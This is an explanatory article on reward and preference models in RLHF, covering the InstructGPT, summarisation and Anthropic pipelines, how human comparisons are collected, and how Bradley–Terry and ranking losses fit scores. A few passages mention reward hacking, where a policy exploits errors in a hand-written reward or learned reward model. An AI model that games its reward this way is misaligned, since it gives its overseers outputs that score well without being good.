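# Reward models and preference models: how human judgements are turned into a score that refines generative models

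## What a reward model is and where it sits in training

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores the outputs of another model. It takes a prompt and an output, such as a question and an answer, and returns a single number, which should be higher the more people would like the output. Developers train it on recorded human judgements, usually choices between two outputs for the same prompt. They then use its scores in place of human judgements to refine a generative model, which produces text, images or video. Many papers call it a preference model instead. The usual method of refinement is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It became a standard part of building chatbots after 2022, when OpenAI described using it for InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, and Anthropic described using it for its own assistant.

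### Why imitation falls short

A language model acquires most of its abilities in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text. The resulting model continues text plausibly, but a plausible continuation is often not a good answer, because it can be wrong, rude or beside the point. The InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), calls the pretraining objective "misaligned" because predicting the next token of a web page is a different goal from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely.

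One remedy is supervised fine-tuning, in which developers train the pretrained model further on examples of good outputs written by people. This helps a good deal, but the model still learns by imitation. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) describes three problems with this. The training objective does not distinguish a serious error, such as an invented fact, from a trivial one, such as a different choice of synonym. It also rewards the model for reproducing every human example, including the poor ones. And when the model generates its own text, it can drift away from the kind of text it was trained on, which lowers quality.

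It would be better to train for quality directly, but that requires a definition of quality that a computer can calculate. For summaries, researchers had a formula called ROUGE, which measures how many words and phrases a summary shares with one that a person wrote, but it tracks human opinion poorly. For a request like "cheer me up", there isn't even a formula like ROUGE to use.

People can often recognise a good result even when they can't state the rule behind their choice or produce the result themselves. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) built their method for such tasks, giving the example of a robot that has to scramble an egg. In Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) expected human feedback to help most where people's intuitions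 are "easy to elicit but difficult to formalize and automate". Asking a person about every output during training would cost far too much, so developers collect a limited number of judgements, fit a model to them, and use that model to score the rest.

### One prompt through the pipeline

The terms "reward" and "policy" come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system tries things out and training strengthens the behaviour that earned a high reward. The reward is a number that measures how well an attempt went, and the policy is the system that makes the attempts. In RLHF, the policy is the generative model, viewed as choosing an output for each prompt.

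Stiennon and colleagues trained models to summarise Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens. In one post, which serves as the example here, a 20-year-old man asks for tips on what he calls his first ever date, although he once had a girlfriend for three years. He met the girl at a festival, they will cycle half an hour to the beach, and he is nervous. The three steps that follow start from a supervised model, which the team made by fine-tuning a pretrained model on many such posts and the summaries that the posters wrote.

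1. *Collect comparisons.* The team samples summaries of the post from the supervised model and other sources, and adds the one that the poster wrote. A labeller reads the post and picks the better of two. Suppose that one candidate mentions only a beach date with a girl he met a few days ago, while the other makes clear that this is a first date, and the labeller picks the second. The record then consists of the post, both summaries and the choice. It contains no grade and no reason.

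2. *Fit the reward model.* The team takes a copy of the supervised model and gives it a new final layer that produces one number instead of predictions about the next token. The network scores the two summaries separately. Training then adjusts its weights so as to raise the score of the chosen summary relative to the rejected one, using a formula that turns the gap between two scores into a probability of preference (the Bradley–Terry model). Stiennon and colleagues released a dataset of 64,832 such comparisons. A network that has found what the labellers' choices have in common can score summaries that nobody has judged.

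3. *Refine the policy.* Another copy of the supervised model becomes the policy. It generates a summary of the post token by token, the reward model scores the finished summary, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm, most often one called PPO (proximal policy optimization), changes the policy's weights so that high-scoring summaries become more probable. No person looks at these outputs.

Step 3 needs another copy of the supervised model, called the reference model, which stays frozen. Training subtracts a penalty from each score based on KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the reference model's. According to Stiennon and colleagues, the penalty discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of output and keeps its outputs similar to those the reward model was trained on.

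After this process, their model's summary of the post described a nervous and excited person cycling to the beach on a first ever date and asking what to do and bring. The supervised model had left out the cycling and the fact that it was a first date. The researchers chose this post because it was short, so it illustrates the mechanism but isn't evidence of average quality. A team can repeat the process by sampling from the new policy, collecting new comparisons and fitting a new reward model. Bai and colleagues did this about once a week for part of their project, whereas most of the comparisons used for InstructGPT were between outputs from the supervised models.

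The pipeline therefore involves several networks with a common origin but different jobs. The table lists the networks used in InstructGPT, including the value function, a helper inside PPO, and gives the prompt counts that Ouyang and colleagues reported.

| Model | What goes in | What comes out | When its training takes place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model (GPT-3) | The text so far | Probabilities for the next token | First, on general internet text |
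| Supervised model, later frozen as the reference model | A prompt and the output so far | Probabilities for the next token | Second, on about 13,000 prompts with answers by labellers |
| Reward model | A prompt and a complete output | One score | Third, on labellers' rankings of outputs for 33,000 prompts |
| Policy | A prompt and the output so far | Probabilities for the next token | Last, on 31,000 prompts with no human labels |
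| Value function | A prompt and the output so far | An estimate of the reward to come | Last, alongside the policy |

During the last stage, the reference model, reward model, policy and value function all have to be in memory at once. *RLHF Workflow* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a serious burden for projects with little hardware. After training, developers normally deploy only the policy.

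The details vary between teams. Stiennon and colleagues made the reward model, policy and value function the same size, while Ouyang and colleagues used a reward model of 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) even for a policy of 175 billion. Bai and colleagues started from a model they had trained to behave as though examples of good assistant dialogues preceded every conversation, which took the place of a supervised stage based on written demonstrations.

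### How it differs from a reward function and a value function

In classic reinforcement learning, which long predates reward models, a researcher writes the reward function by hand. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025), gives the example of a simulated walking robot whose reward adds up terms for staying upright and moving forward and subtracts a penalty for effort. Anyone can read such a formula and see what it rewards. But if a formula omits something important, bad behaviour can earn a high reward, a failure known as reward hacking, and for many goals no adequate formula exists. Christiano and colleagues used human comparisons to train a simulated robot to do a backflip, and remarked that it was unclear how to write a reward function for that by hand.

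A reward model has the same place in the training loop as a hand-written reward function, but it is learned from data. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* compares it to the part of the environment that provides rewards in ordinary reinforcement learning, except that developers learn this part from people's preferences. For text, learning the reward seems to have helped early on. When Stiennon and colleagues optimised summaries for their reward model and, separately, for ROUGE, human judges preferred the summaries optimised for the reward model. However, nobody can read the learned function as they could a hand-written formula, and it too can be wrong in ways that a policy exploits. Developers still use hand-written rules where a program can check the answer, as with a unit test for code.

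Readers may confuse the reward model with the value function, because both take in text and return a number, and because Stiennon's and Ouyang's teams both started the value function from the reward model's weights. The reward model scores finished outputs, while the value function works on unfinished ones. Once the policy has generated the first few words of a summary about a date tomorrow, for example, the value function estimates the reward the complete summary will earn if the current policy continues it. PPO compares that estimate with the reward the summary actually earned, and raises the probability of choices that turned out better than expected. The correct estimate changes as the policy improves, so the value function has to keep learning throughout reinforcement learning. The reward model normally stays fixed during that stage. It is trained on human choices, which the value function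 never uses directly.

A developer can interpret a score of 2.3 only by comparing it with the score of another output for the same prompt. In Lambert's derivation, only differences between scores matter, so adding ten points to every output's score would not change any predicted choice. Yet he describes the score in passing as the probability that a text is "of high quality". *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) more carefully treats it as a learned signal of preference whose absolute value has no meaning as a probability. A high score also does not guarantee that an answer is correct. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, calls the reward model "a proxy trained from comparisons, not an absolute measurement device".

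### Two names, and sometimes two things

OpenAI usually uses the term "reward model" and Anthropic used "preference model", but in the 2022 papers they mean the same kind of network. Bai and colleagues used the scores of their preference models as rewards. When they compared their work with InstructGPT, they referred to the size of OpenAI's "preference models", although OpenAI's paper calls them reward models throughout. Lambert puts one term in brackets after the other.

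A few papers reserve "preference model" for a network that takes two outputs at once. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) defines it as a function that takes a prompt and two responses and returns the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers the first response. Because this kind of model doesn't score each response separately, it can represent preferences that run in a circle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. Separate scores can't, because they force all outputs into a single ranking. Munos and colleagues note that a population's pooled preferences can be circular even if every individual's preferences are consistent.

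Dong and colleagues trained both kinds from the same 8-billion-parameter language model on the same data. Their pairwise model reads the prompt with two responses labelled A and B, and its preference is the probability it gives to the letter A rather than B. They shuffled the order during training because such a model may favour whichever response comes first. On RewardBench, a test that uses pairs with a known better answer, the pairwise model got 94.7% of the reasoning pairs right, compared with 86.4% for the other model. The two were within two points of each other on chat and safety. The paper's terms are inconsistent, and elsewhere it uses "preference model" for both kinds. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (2025) avoids this problem by calling models that compare candidates "preference ranking models".

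Statisticians also use "preference model" in a still older sense, to mean an assumed rule for how people choose, with no trained network involved. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) uses the term this way. It tests whether people's choices between two clips of behaviour fit the total reward in each clip or the regret, which is roughly how far the behaviour fell short of the best available.

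### Where the method came from

The statistical core of reward models dates from 1952, when Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a method for estimating the strengths of items from paired comparisons. *Paired Comparisons*, a later review by Bradley, lists food technology, marketing research and sport as the method's main uses. From about 2011 several groups trained agents from human rankings, mostly on small problems with hand-coded features. This work became known as preference-based reinforcement learning. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind used the same basic approach with deep neural networks and applied it to Atari games and simulated robots. Researchers at OpenAI applied the method to language models in 2019. Stiennon and colleagues followed in 2020 with larger models and much closer supervision of the labellers, after the 2019 team had found that its labellers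 disagreed with its researchers about what made a summary good.

Earlier models had each learned one narrow task. In 2022 Ouyang and colleagues applied the pipeline to requests customers had typed into OpenAI's system, from brainstorming to rewriting, with about 40 contractors as labellers. The labellers preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Bai and colleagues, who published their assistant the same year, had crowdworkers hold open-ended conversations with it and choose between two replies at each turn. They collected judgements of helpfulness and harmfulness in separate datasets because being helpful and being harmless often conflict.

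## Collecting the human comparisons

To collect comparisons, a team has to choose prompts, generate outputs for them, recruit people to judge those outputs and decide what the judges should record. Three early projects made these choices differently.

| | Stiennon and colleagues | Ouyang and colleagues | Bai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Summarising Reddit posts | Following written requests | Open-ended chat |
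| Raters | Freelancers and workers from two labelling firms, closely coached | About 40 contractors who passed a screening test | Crowdworkers, lightly supervised |
| Each judgement | Choice between two summaries | Ranking of 4 to 9 outputs | Choice between two replies at each turn |
| Dataset | 64,832 comparisons | Rankings for 33,000 training prompts | 118,000 helpfulness comparisons and 44,000 red-teaming comparisons |

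Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave, for example by asking it to help plan a bank robbery.

### Prompts and candidate outputs

For summarisation, the prompts were existing Reddit posts. Stiennon's team started with about 3 million and kept 123,169, choosing forums that a general reader could follow and posts whose own summaries were 24 to 48 tokens long. They kept this range narrow to stop labellers from simply judging summaries by their length.

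OpenAI drew most of the InstructGPT prompts from the Playground, a web page where customers tried out its models and saw a notice that the company might train on what they typed. Ouyang and colleagues removed near-duplicates, took no more than about 200 prompts from any one customer and filtered out personal details. The labellers wrote the first prompts themselves, because people rarely typed instructions into the original GPT-3. In Anthropic's project, crowdworkers wrote all the prompts as their side of a conversation.

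The candidate outputs usually come from the current version of the model under development. Stiennon's team had no systematic plan and sampled from whichever models seemed useful at the time. The team's data include 12,779 comparisons between a poster's own summary and one from an early supervised model, and several thousand comparisons of summaries from later policies trained with reinforcement learning.

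Bai and colleagues divided their data by the model that wrote the replies. They collected 44,000 helpfulness comparisons with an initial model that had no RLHF training. For another 52,000, the system generated several replies, usually 16, and used an early preference model to choose which to show. The last 22,000 came from models trained with RLHF. The harmlessness data came from red-teaming, and the initial model produced 42,000 of those 44,000 comparisons, so they contain few replies from later models.

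### What the rater sees and records

Stiennon's labellers worked on a custom website. Before seeing the original post, they wrote a "naive interpretation" of each summary, meaning what a reader would understand from the summary alone. This exposed ambiguities that a labeller who already knew the story would have missed. They then read the post and compared the summaries on a nine-point scale, from confident that one was better to confident that the other was. The instructions listed six qualities in rough order of importance: essence, clarity, accuracy, purpose, concision and style. They gave no formula for weighing these qualities against each other, so labellers had to learn this from practice and feedback.

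New labellers completed paid training on a shared set of summaries, and for some of these they immediately saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. Afterwards, 10% to 20% of each person's work came from a common pool so that the team could measure agreement. The researchers held office hours, discussed disagreements on video calls and dismissed the weakest performers. They also put the same kind of comparison into most batches to check whether the labellers' standards were drifting.

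Besides ranking outputs, InstructGPT's labellers rated them from 1 to 7 and ticked boxes for specific faults, such as invented facts or violent content. Ouyang and colleagues had first asked whether an output was "potentially harmful", but dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how someone might use the text. For potentially harmful requests, the team told labellers to prioritise helpfulness to the user when labelling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation. The reward model therefore learned a somewhat different standard from the one the team used to judge the finished model.

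Anthropic's crowdworkers picked the more helpful and honest reply in the helpfulness task and the more harmful one in the red-teaming task, and each conversation continued from the reply they picked. As a result, the helpfulness conversations tended to improve as they went on and the red-teaming conversations tended to get worse. Bai and colleagues came to think this made it harder to train a model that was both helpful and harmless, and advised other teams to have people choose the better reply in both tasks.

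The researchers gave the crowdworkers little further direction, hoping that variety and the "wisdom of the crowd" would make the data as useful as a smaller, more carefully checked dataset. About 20 prolific workers produced roughly 80% of the early data, and the researchers vetted them mainly by reading their conversations, assuming that people who write well also judge well. They told workers that lying isn't helpful, but didn't expect them to check many facts. Workers often preferred replies with broken web links.

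### Why comparisons and not ratings

A rating is only useful if different raters use the scale in the same way. Suppose one person rates two answers 5 and 4, and a stricter person rates them 3 and 2. Their ratings differ, but both prefer the first answer, and a comparison records only that preference. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) faced this problem in *Skywork-Reward-V2* when they combined labels from people and language models. They accepted that scoring responses one at a time had worked better in other research, but chose comparisons because they could not hold people and models to a shared standard.

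Comparisons discard information too. If we know only that B beat A, we can't tell whether B was excellent or just the better of two poor answers. Google's LaMDA, a chatbot from the same period as InstructGPT, used absolute ratings for its training data. However, Lambert reports in *Lecture 8* of his course on RLHF that almost everyone now trains on pairs and keeps ratings as extra information.

A rating form can capture some of the information that a bare choice loses. Lambert contrasts two scales. One has five points with a tie in the middle, like the scale used by the public comparison site LMArena. The other, from Anthropic's early work, has eight points and no middle, so raters had to choose. When two answers are equally good, a forced choice is effectively random but looks like a real preference in the data. Allowing ties avoids this, but a tie doesn't indicate which output a reward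 model should score higher, and teams often leave ties out of training.

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a public dataset from the chip company NVIDIA, contains ties even though raters couldn't choose one. Each rater chose one of six grades, from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better", or marked neither response as valid. The team averaged the three closest judgements and rounded the result. If one rater slightly preferred the first response and two slightly preferred the second, the average rounded to zero, a tie. The team didn't train its reward models on these ties.

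Recording how strongly raters prefer one response helps to separate clear cases from doubtful ones, but teams have treated the doubtful ones differently. Bai and colleagues discarded comparisons with the weakest available preference and weighted the rest equally. Stiennon and colleagues found that low-confidence labels improved the reward model less than high-confidence ones but were still worth including. In the NVIDIA data, reported strength also varied with the company managing the raters. One company's raters mostly gave clear preferences, while those at another, who worked on languages other than English, mostly gave ratings at or near a tie. Wang and colleagues suggest that the companies may have trained their raters differently, but the prompts also differed, so the cause isn't clear.

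Rankings produce more comparisons per prompt. A labeller who ranks *K* outputs provides a preference for each of *K*(*K* − 1)/2 pairs, which is 6 pairs for four outputs and 36 for nine. Complete rankings for 33,000 prompts would contain between about 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs. These pairs provide less information than the same number of separate judgements because some follow from others. If A ranks above B and B ranks above C, then A must rank above C. When Ouyang's team shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted (it learned the training examples too closely to judge new ones well) in a single pass over the data, so the team changed its training formula to process each prompt's pairs together.

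### How often people agree

Two people choosing at random would agree half the time. Stiennon and colleagues found that their labellers agreed with the researchers on 77% of comparisons (±2 points), while the researchers agreed with each other on 73% (±4). The difference could be due to chance, but the figures suggest that coaching had brought the labellers to the point where they agreed with the researchers about as often as the researchers agreed with each other. InstructGPT's training labellers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A separate group, who had not taken the screening test and had produced no training data, agreed 77.3% of the time.

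Bai and colleagues at Anthropic agreed with their crowdworkers only about 63% of the time. Lighter supervision may explain part of the difference, but the tasks also differed, and the researchers suspected that the roughly 320 comparisons they checked were a poor sample. They also found agreement hard to use as a measure of quality in open-ended chat. Workers who raised difficult subjects often had lower agreement scores, because it was harder to choose between two sophisticated replies.

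Difficulty made a large difference even within the summarisation project. Labellers' agreement with the researchers ranged from about 65% for the least proficient on the closest pairs to about 85% for the most proficient on the easiest. Researchers agreed with each other about 95% of the time on comparisons they had discussed. This suggests that some disagreements arise because one person overlooked a detail, although discussion can also simply persuade people to agree.

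Disagreement between labellers limits how accurate a reward model can appear to be. Developers usually measure accuracy by how often the model gives the higher score to the output that a labeller chose. When labellers would choose differently, even a perfect model will sometimes count as wrong.

InstructGPT's labellers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, so the best possible reward model would match somewhere between about 73% and 84% of individual labels. The upper figure assumes that on every pair a labeller picks the more popular output with the same probability *q*, independently of other labellers. Two labellers then agree with probability *q*² + (1 − *q*)², which equals 72.6% when *q* is about 0.84, so a model that always picked the popular output would match 84% of labels. Real pairs vary in difficulty, which lowers the limit. The lower figure assumes the extreme case, in which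 labellers are unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest. An agreement rate of 72.6% would then mean that 45.2% of pairs were unanimous, and the best possible model would match all the labels on those pairs and half the labels on the others, or 72.6% in total.

Ouyang and colleagues found that their reward models predicted labellers' choices with 72.4% accuracy for labellers who had contributed to the training data and 69.6% for those who had not. Much of the models' apparent error could therefore be disagreement among labellers.

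The limit applies to measured accuracy, but a model can be better than the individual labels it learned from if their random errors cancel out. Anthropic's largest preference model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did, even though it had learned only from crowdworkers. Errors that most labellers share don't cancel out, nor do real differences in taste between groups.

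When Stiennon's team took the majority choice of three labellers for each pair, agreement with the researchers rose from 72% to 77%. The team still usually collected only one label per pair, so that the same amount of work could cover more comparisons.

### Specialist raters

As models improved, their answers became harder for a general crowd to judge. The NVIDIA dataset contains 40,476 samples, including 8,857 on programming, 4,918 on science, technology, engineering or mathematics, and 8,063 in languages other than English. Wang and colleagues required judges to have a relevant degree for the scientific samples, work experience in software engineering for the programming samples, and fluency in the language for the non-English samples. More than 6,400 people from 77 countries and regions took part, and three to five of them judged each sample.

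Each rater also wrote a sentence or two explaining the choice. Programming specialists had to consider whether the code had enough comments and followed established style, in addition to the general criteria. Raters could check facts with a search engine but could not use AI tools. They also had to skip certain requests, including those for medical, legal or financial advice and for unsafe content. A reward model trained only on this dataset would have no direct examples of how people want such requests answered.

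The reported agreement is very high, with a weighted Cohen's kappa of 0.89. Kappa measures agreement corrected for chance, where 1 is perfect, and the weighted form penalises large disagreements more than small ones. The figure can't be compared directly with the percentages from earlier projects. Before calculating it, the team kept only the three judgements closest together for each sample and removed samples where even those differed widely. This filtering may well produce cleaner training data, but it also removes questions on which competent people disagree.

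### Feedback from products

Developers can also collect judgements from the people who use their products. Lambert gives an example in which ChatGPT displayed answers from two test models side by side and asked the user to choose. Many products instead have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, which record a rating of a single answer. Some training methods, such as Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, can use these ratings directly.

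Unlike hired labellers, users know what they meant by their requests. InstructGPT's labellers had to infer a customer's intention from the prompt, and Ouyang's team acknowledged that they could get it wrong. But users have no training or shared instructions, and may give a choice little thought. The two answers in Lambert's ChatGPT example are so alike that choosing between them provides very little information. Lambert lists as an open question whether judgements collected from paid workers carry over to the people who eventually use a product.

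Outsiders can seldom check how companies combine these sources, because few developers publish both their human preference data and how they collected it. Contracts with data vendors often restrict publication. Lambert says a typical contract costs about $500,000, and that much of the early work is thrown away while the two sides settle what they want. OpenAI released its full InstructGPT labelling instructions but later deleted them, and Lambert now hosts a recovered copy.

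### Large sets curated by people and models

A team can also start from comparisons that others have published and pay people to check a small share of them. Liu and colleagues, at the Chinese company Skywork AI, gathered 40 million pairs from more than 40 public sources and kept 26 million after checking. In the first stage, people verified a set of "gold" labels and language models produced a larger set of "silver" ones. The team trained a reward model on the silver labels, tested it on the gold ones and looked for unchecked pairs similar to those the model had got wrong. Language models then labelled these pairs, guided by similar human-labelled examples in their instructions. The team repeated this eight times and collected about a million pairs.

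The second stage involved no people. The best reward model so far checked the published label on each remaining pair, and language models judged the pairs where its scores did not match the label. A separate reward model, trained only on the human-verified labels, also filtered the pairs. Many of the rejected pairs were usable with their labels reversed, which suggests that many of the published labels favored the wrong response.

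The team also measured how much the human work contributed to the reward model's average score on a set of benchmarks. Filtering by language models alone raised the score by 0.1 points, which could be chance. People who saw only the conversation and the two responses raised it by 0.4 points, from 71.0. Adding notes on the type of task and the qualities to look for increased the gain to 1.1 points, and the full protocol increased it to 3.2. The protocol required raters to check factual claims with a search engine and to run code, and it allowed them to consult AI assistants as long as they made the final decision themselves.

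The three groups of pairs in that test were not identical, and reward models trained on them beforehand had differed by up to 0.6 points. The smaller gains are therefore uncertain, but the gain from the full protocol is much larger than that difference. The people who followed the full protocol used AI tools, which NVIDIA's raters could not, so the experiment doesn't show how much careful people would have achieved with a search engine alone.

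## Fitting a score to the comparisons

A model that predicts house prices is trained on examples that include the correct price. Comparisons don't include scores, so developers assume a rule that turns the scores of two outputs into the probability that a person chooses one over the other. They then train the reward model to produce scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

### The network

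A reward model usually starts as a copy of a language model. As a language model processes text, it computes a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, for each token. Its output layer turns the latest token's hidden state into probabilities for the next token. To make a reward model, developers replace this layer with a much smaller one, which multiplies each number in the hidden state by a weight and adds up the results to produce the score.

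The new layer normally uses the hidden state at the last token, often a special end-of-text marker, as Lambert describes. These language models process text from left to right, so the hidden state at each token can reflect only that token and the ones before it. Only the last token's hidden state can reflect the whole prompt and output.

A reward model that starts from a language model doesn't have to learn language from the comparisons. Which version of the language model developers start from may not matter much. Mostly for historical reasons, Ouyang and colleagues started their final reward model from a GPT-3 model that they had fine-tuned on public datasets such as question-answering tests. They got similar results starting from plain GPT-3 or from their supervised model.

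### From scores to probabilities

The Bradley–Terry model gives each item a strength, which is a positive number. The probability that people prefer A to B is A's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths, so an item of strength 3 beats an item of strength 1 in 75% of comparisons. A reward model's score *r* is the natural logarithm of the strength, which can be any number, positive or negative. In terms of scores, the formula becomes:

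P(A preferred to B) = σ(*r*(A) − *r*(B)), where σ(*d*) = 1 / (1 + *e*⁻ᵈ)

The logistic function σ turns the gap between two scores into a probability. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 5 gives 99.3%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo system in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other.

Training needs a measure of how badly the scores fit each recorded choice. This measure, called the loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the choice the rater made:

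loss = −log σ(*r*(chosen) − *r*(rejected))

Suppose the reward model gives one summary a score of 1.2 and another a score of 0.2. The gap is 1, so the predicted probability that a rater prefers the first summary is 0.73. The loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31, if the rater prefers the first summary, and −log 0.27, or 1.31, if the rater prefers the second. Training adjusts the network's weights to lower the average loss over all the comparisons.

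For each comparison, the gradient of the loss pushes the chosen output's score up and the rejected output's score down by equal amounts. The size of the push is the probability the model gave to the opposite choice. In the example, the push is 0.27 if the rater agrees with the model and 0.73 if the rater disagrees. If the model already gives the rater's choice a 99% probability, the comparison has almost no effect.

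These pushes balance when the predicted probability of a choice matches the share of raters who make it. If 100 people judge the two summaries and 73 choose the first, 73 pushes of 0.27 widen the gap and 27 pushes of 0.73 narrow it. The two totals are equal, so the gap stays at 1.

Real datasets rarely contain so many judgements of the same pair. With only one judgement, widening the gap in favour of the preferred output always lowers the loss, so no finite gap fits best. The gaps stay moderate partly because the same weights have to fit many other comparisons, including some that push the gap the other way, and partly because developers stop training early. According to Lambert, they most commonly make a single pass through the data.

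### What a single scale assumes

Suppose raters prefer output A to output B in 8 of 10 comparisons and prefer B to C in 7 of 10. The fitted model also makes a prediction for A against C, even though nobody has compared them.

| Pair | Recorded choices | Fitted score gap | Predicted preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 8 of 10 | ln 4 ≈ 1.39 | 80% |
| B over C | 7 of 10 | ln(7/3) ≈ 0.85 | 70% |
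| A over C | None | ln(28/3) ≈ 2.23 | 90% |

The score gap between A and C is the sum of the gaps between A and B and between B and C. Expressed as strengths, the scores of A, B and C are 28, 7 and 3, so A's chance of being preferred to C is 28/31. Filling in missing comparisons this way is useful because raters can judge only a tiny fraction of the possible pairs. But the prediction is right only if all three outputs lie on a single scale.

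The model assumes that if people prefer A to B and B to C, they also prefer A to C. It also assumes that the strengths of the first two preferences determine the strength of the third. If raters actually preferred A to C only 60% of the time, their preferences would still put the outputs in a clear order, but no three scores could reproduce all three percentages, so training would settle on scores that only approximate them.

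An error of this second kind may do little harm. Sun and Shen (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, argue that a reward model only needs to put outputs in the right order, even if its scores stretch or compress the true values. They propose an alternative training objective that works with ordinary binary classifiers, which sort examples into two classes. Correct order is enough for picking the best of several outputs, but reinforcement learning also depends on the size of the gaps between scores, so a distorted scale could still matter.

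*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives the Bradley–Terry formula as a special case of a more general probabilistic model of reward. The two agree only under particular assumptions about the probability distributions.

Cycles cause a more serious failure. Suppose raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each 70% of the time. Each of the three score gaps would have to be about 0.85, but gaps around a loop always add up to zero. The best fit gives all three outputs the same score, so it predicts 50% for every pair instead of 70%.

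A sensible rater could produce such a cycle by always picking the output that is better on at least two of three qualities. Suppose the outputs rank A > B > C on accuracy, B > C > A on clarity, and C > A > B on brevity. Then A beats B on accuracy and brevity, B beats C on accuracy and clarity, and C beats A on clarity and brevity. In *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons*, Makhijani and Ugander (2018) built a statistical model based on this kind of majority vote and showed that a three-dimensional version can represent cycles of any length and strength.

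### Fixing the zero point

The loss depends only on the differences between scores, so the comparisons can't determine the scores' zero point. They also can't determine how scores for different prompts compare, because each comparison involves a single prompt.

Developers choose the zero point. Ouyang's team added a constant to the reward model's output so that the answers written by labellers had an average score of zero. A positive score then meant, very roughly, that an output was better than a typical labeller's answer. Christiano's team shifted its rewards to an average of zero and rescaled them to a constant standard deviation (a measure of spread).

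Rescaling the scores, unlike shifting them, changes the predicted probabilities. Doubling the scores of 1.2 and 0.2 in the earlier example would widen the gap from 1 to 2 and raise the predicted preference from 73% to 88%. Rescaled scores can still serve as rewards, but putting their gaps into the formula no longer gives the fitted probabilities.

### Learning from whole rankings

InstructGPT's reward model overfitted on shuffled pairs because shuffling repeated the same outputs within a single pass. With nine outputs, each appears in eight pairs, so the network could train on the same text in eight separate updates. Ouyang and colleagues also saw rapid overfitting when they trained the model for more than one pass.

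Their solution was to keep all the pairs from one ranking together as a single element of a training batch. The network scores each of the nine outputs once, and the loss is the average over all 36 pairs:

loss for one prompt = the average of −log σ(*r*(better) − *r*(worse)) over all *K*(*K* − 1)/2 pairs

The network's weights then changed once in response to the whole ranking. This stopped the reward model from overfitting in one pass through the data and greatly improved its accuracy on new comparisons. It also saved computation, because nine runs of the network scored all 36 pairs. Each batch held 64 prompts, and so up to 2,304 comparisons. The team left out ties.

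Lambert points out another benefit of averaging. A prompt with nine ranked outputs produces six times as many pairs as a prompt with four, so without averaging it would have a correspondingly larger influence on the reward model.

Developers can also fit the ranking as a whole with the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to more than two items. It treats a ranking as a series of choices, where the rater picks the best output, then the best of the rest, and so on. With the strengths of 28, 7 and 3 from the earlier example, the probability that A comes first is 28/38. The probability that B then beats C is 7/10, so the ranking A, B, C has a probability of about 52%. According to Lambert, the developers of the Starling language models used a loss of this kind.

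### Allowing for mistakes, ties and strong preferences

The basic formula gives a very low probability to a rater choosing an output that scores far below the other. But people sometimes click the wrong button or miss something obvious. If the gap is 10 and the rater picks the lower-scoring output, the loss is about 10, so one mistake can add more to the total loss than many ordinary comparisons combined.

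Christiano and colleagues dealt with this by assuming that a person answers at random 10% of the time. They reasoned that people make some errors at a constant rate, however obvious the better choice is. Half of the random answers favour each side, so the predicted probability becomes 0.9σ(*d*) + 0.05, which always lies between 5% and 95%. The loss from a single comparison therefore never exceeds about 3. When the gap is very large, a contrary answer hardly moves the scores, because under this formula it is probably a mistake.

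They changed other parts of the basic method too. Their human raters compared video clips one to two seconds long, so the reward model scored each moment and the formula compared the totals for the two clips. They counted a tie as half a vote for each clip, which pulls the two totals together, and left out pairs that a rater could not compare. They trained several reward models, together called an ensemble, on different random samples of the data, normalised each model's output separately and averaged the results. An ensemble can also offer some protection when a policy exploits one model's errors. They used disagreement within the ensemble to decide which clips to show raters next, although in some tasks this made the results worse.

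Some developers have tried to use the strength of a preference as well as its direction. Lambert describes a loss that Meta proposed for its Llama 2 models, which subtracts a margin *m* from the score gap:

loss = −log σ(*r*(chosen) − *r*(rejected) − *m*)

In Lambert's example, raters give the chosen output 5 points for quality and the rejected one 2, so the margin is 3. If the reward model currently scores the chosen output 1 point higher, adding the margin raises the loss from 0.31 to 2.13 and the gradient that pushes the scores apart from 0.27 to 0.88. Training therefore keeps separating outputs that raters consider very different, even after the model ranks them correctly. However, the score gap no longer directly reflects how often people would prefer one output to the other. Lambert reports that Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 because the improvement shrank as the team scaled up.

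### Separate scores for separate qualities

A reward model can also return several scores, such as one for helpfulness and one for safety. Suppose output A scores 2 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, while output B scores 1 and 2. With equal weights, B has the higher total, but if helpfulness counts for 80% and safety for 20%, A wins by 1.6 to 1.2. Separate scores let developers see why one output beat another and change the weights without collecting new comparisons. But they require training data that distinguishes the qualities, which a single overall choice doesn't provide.

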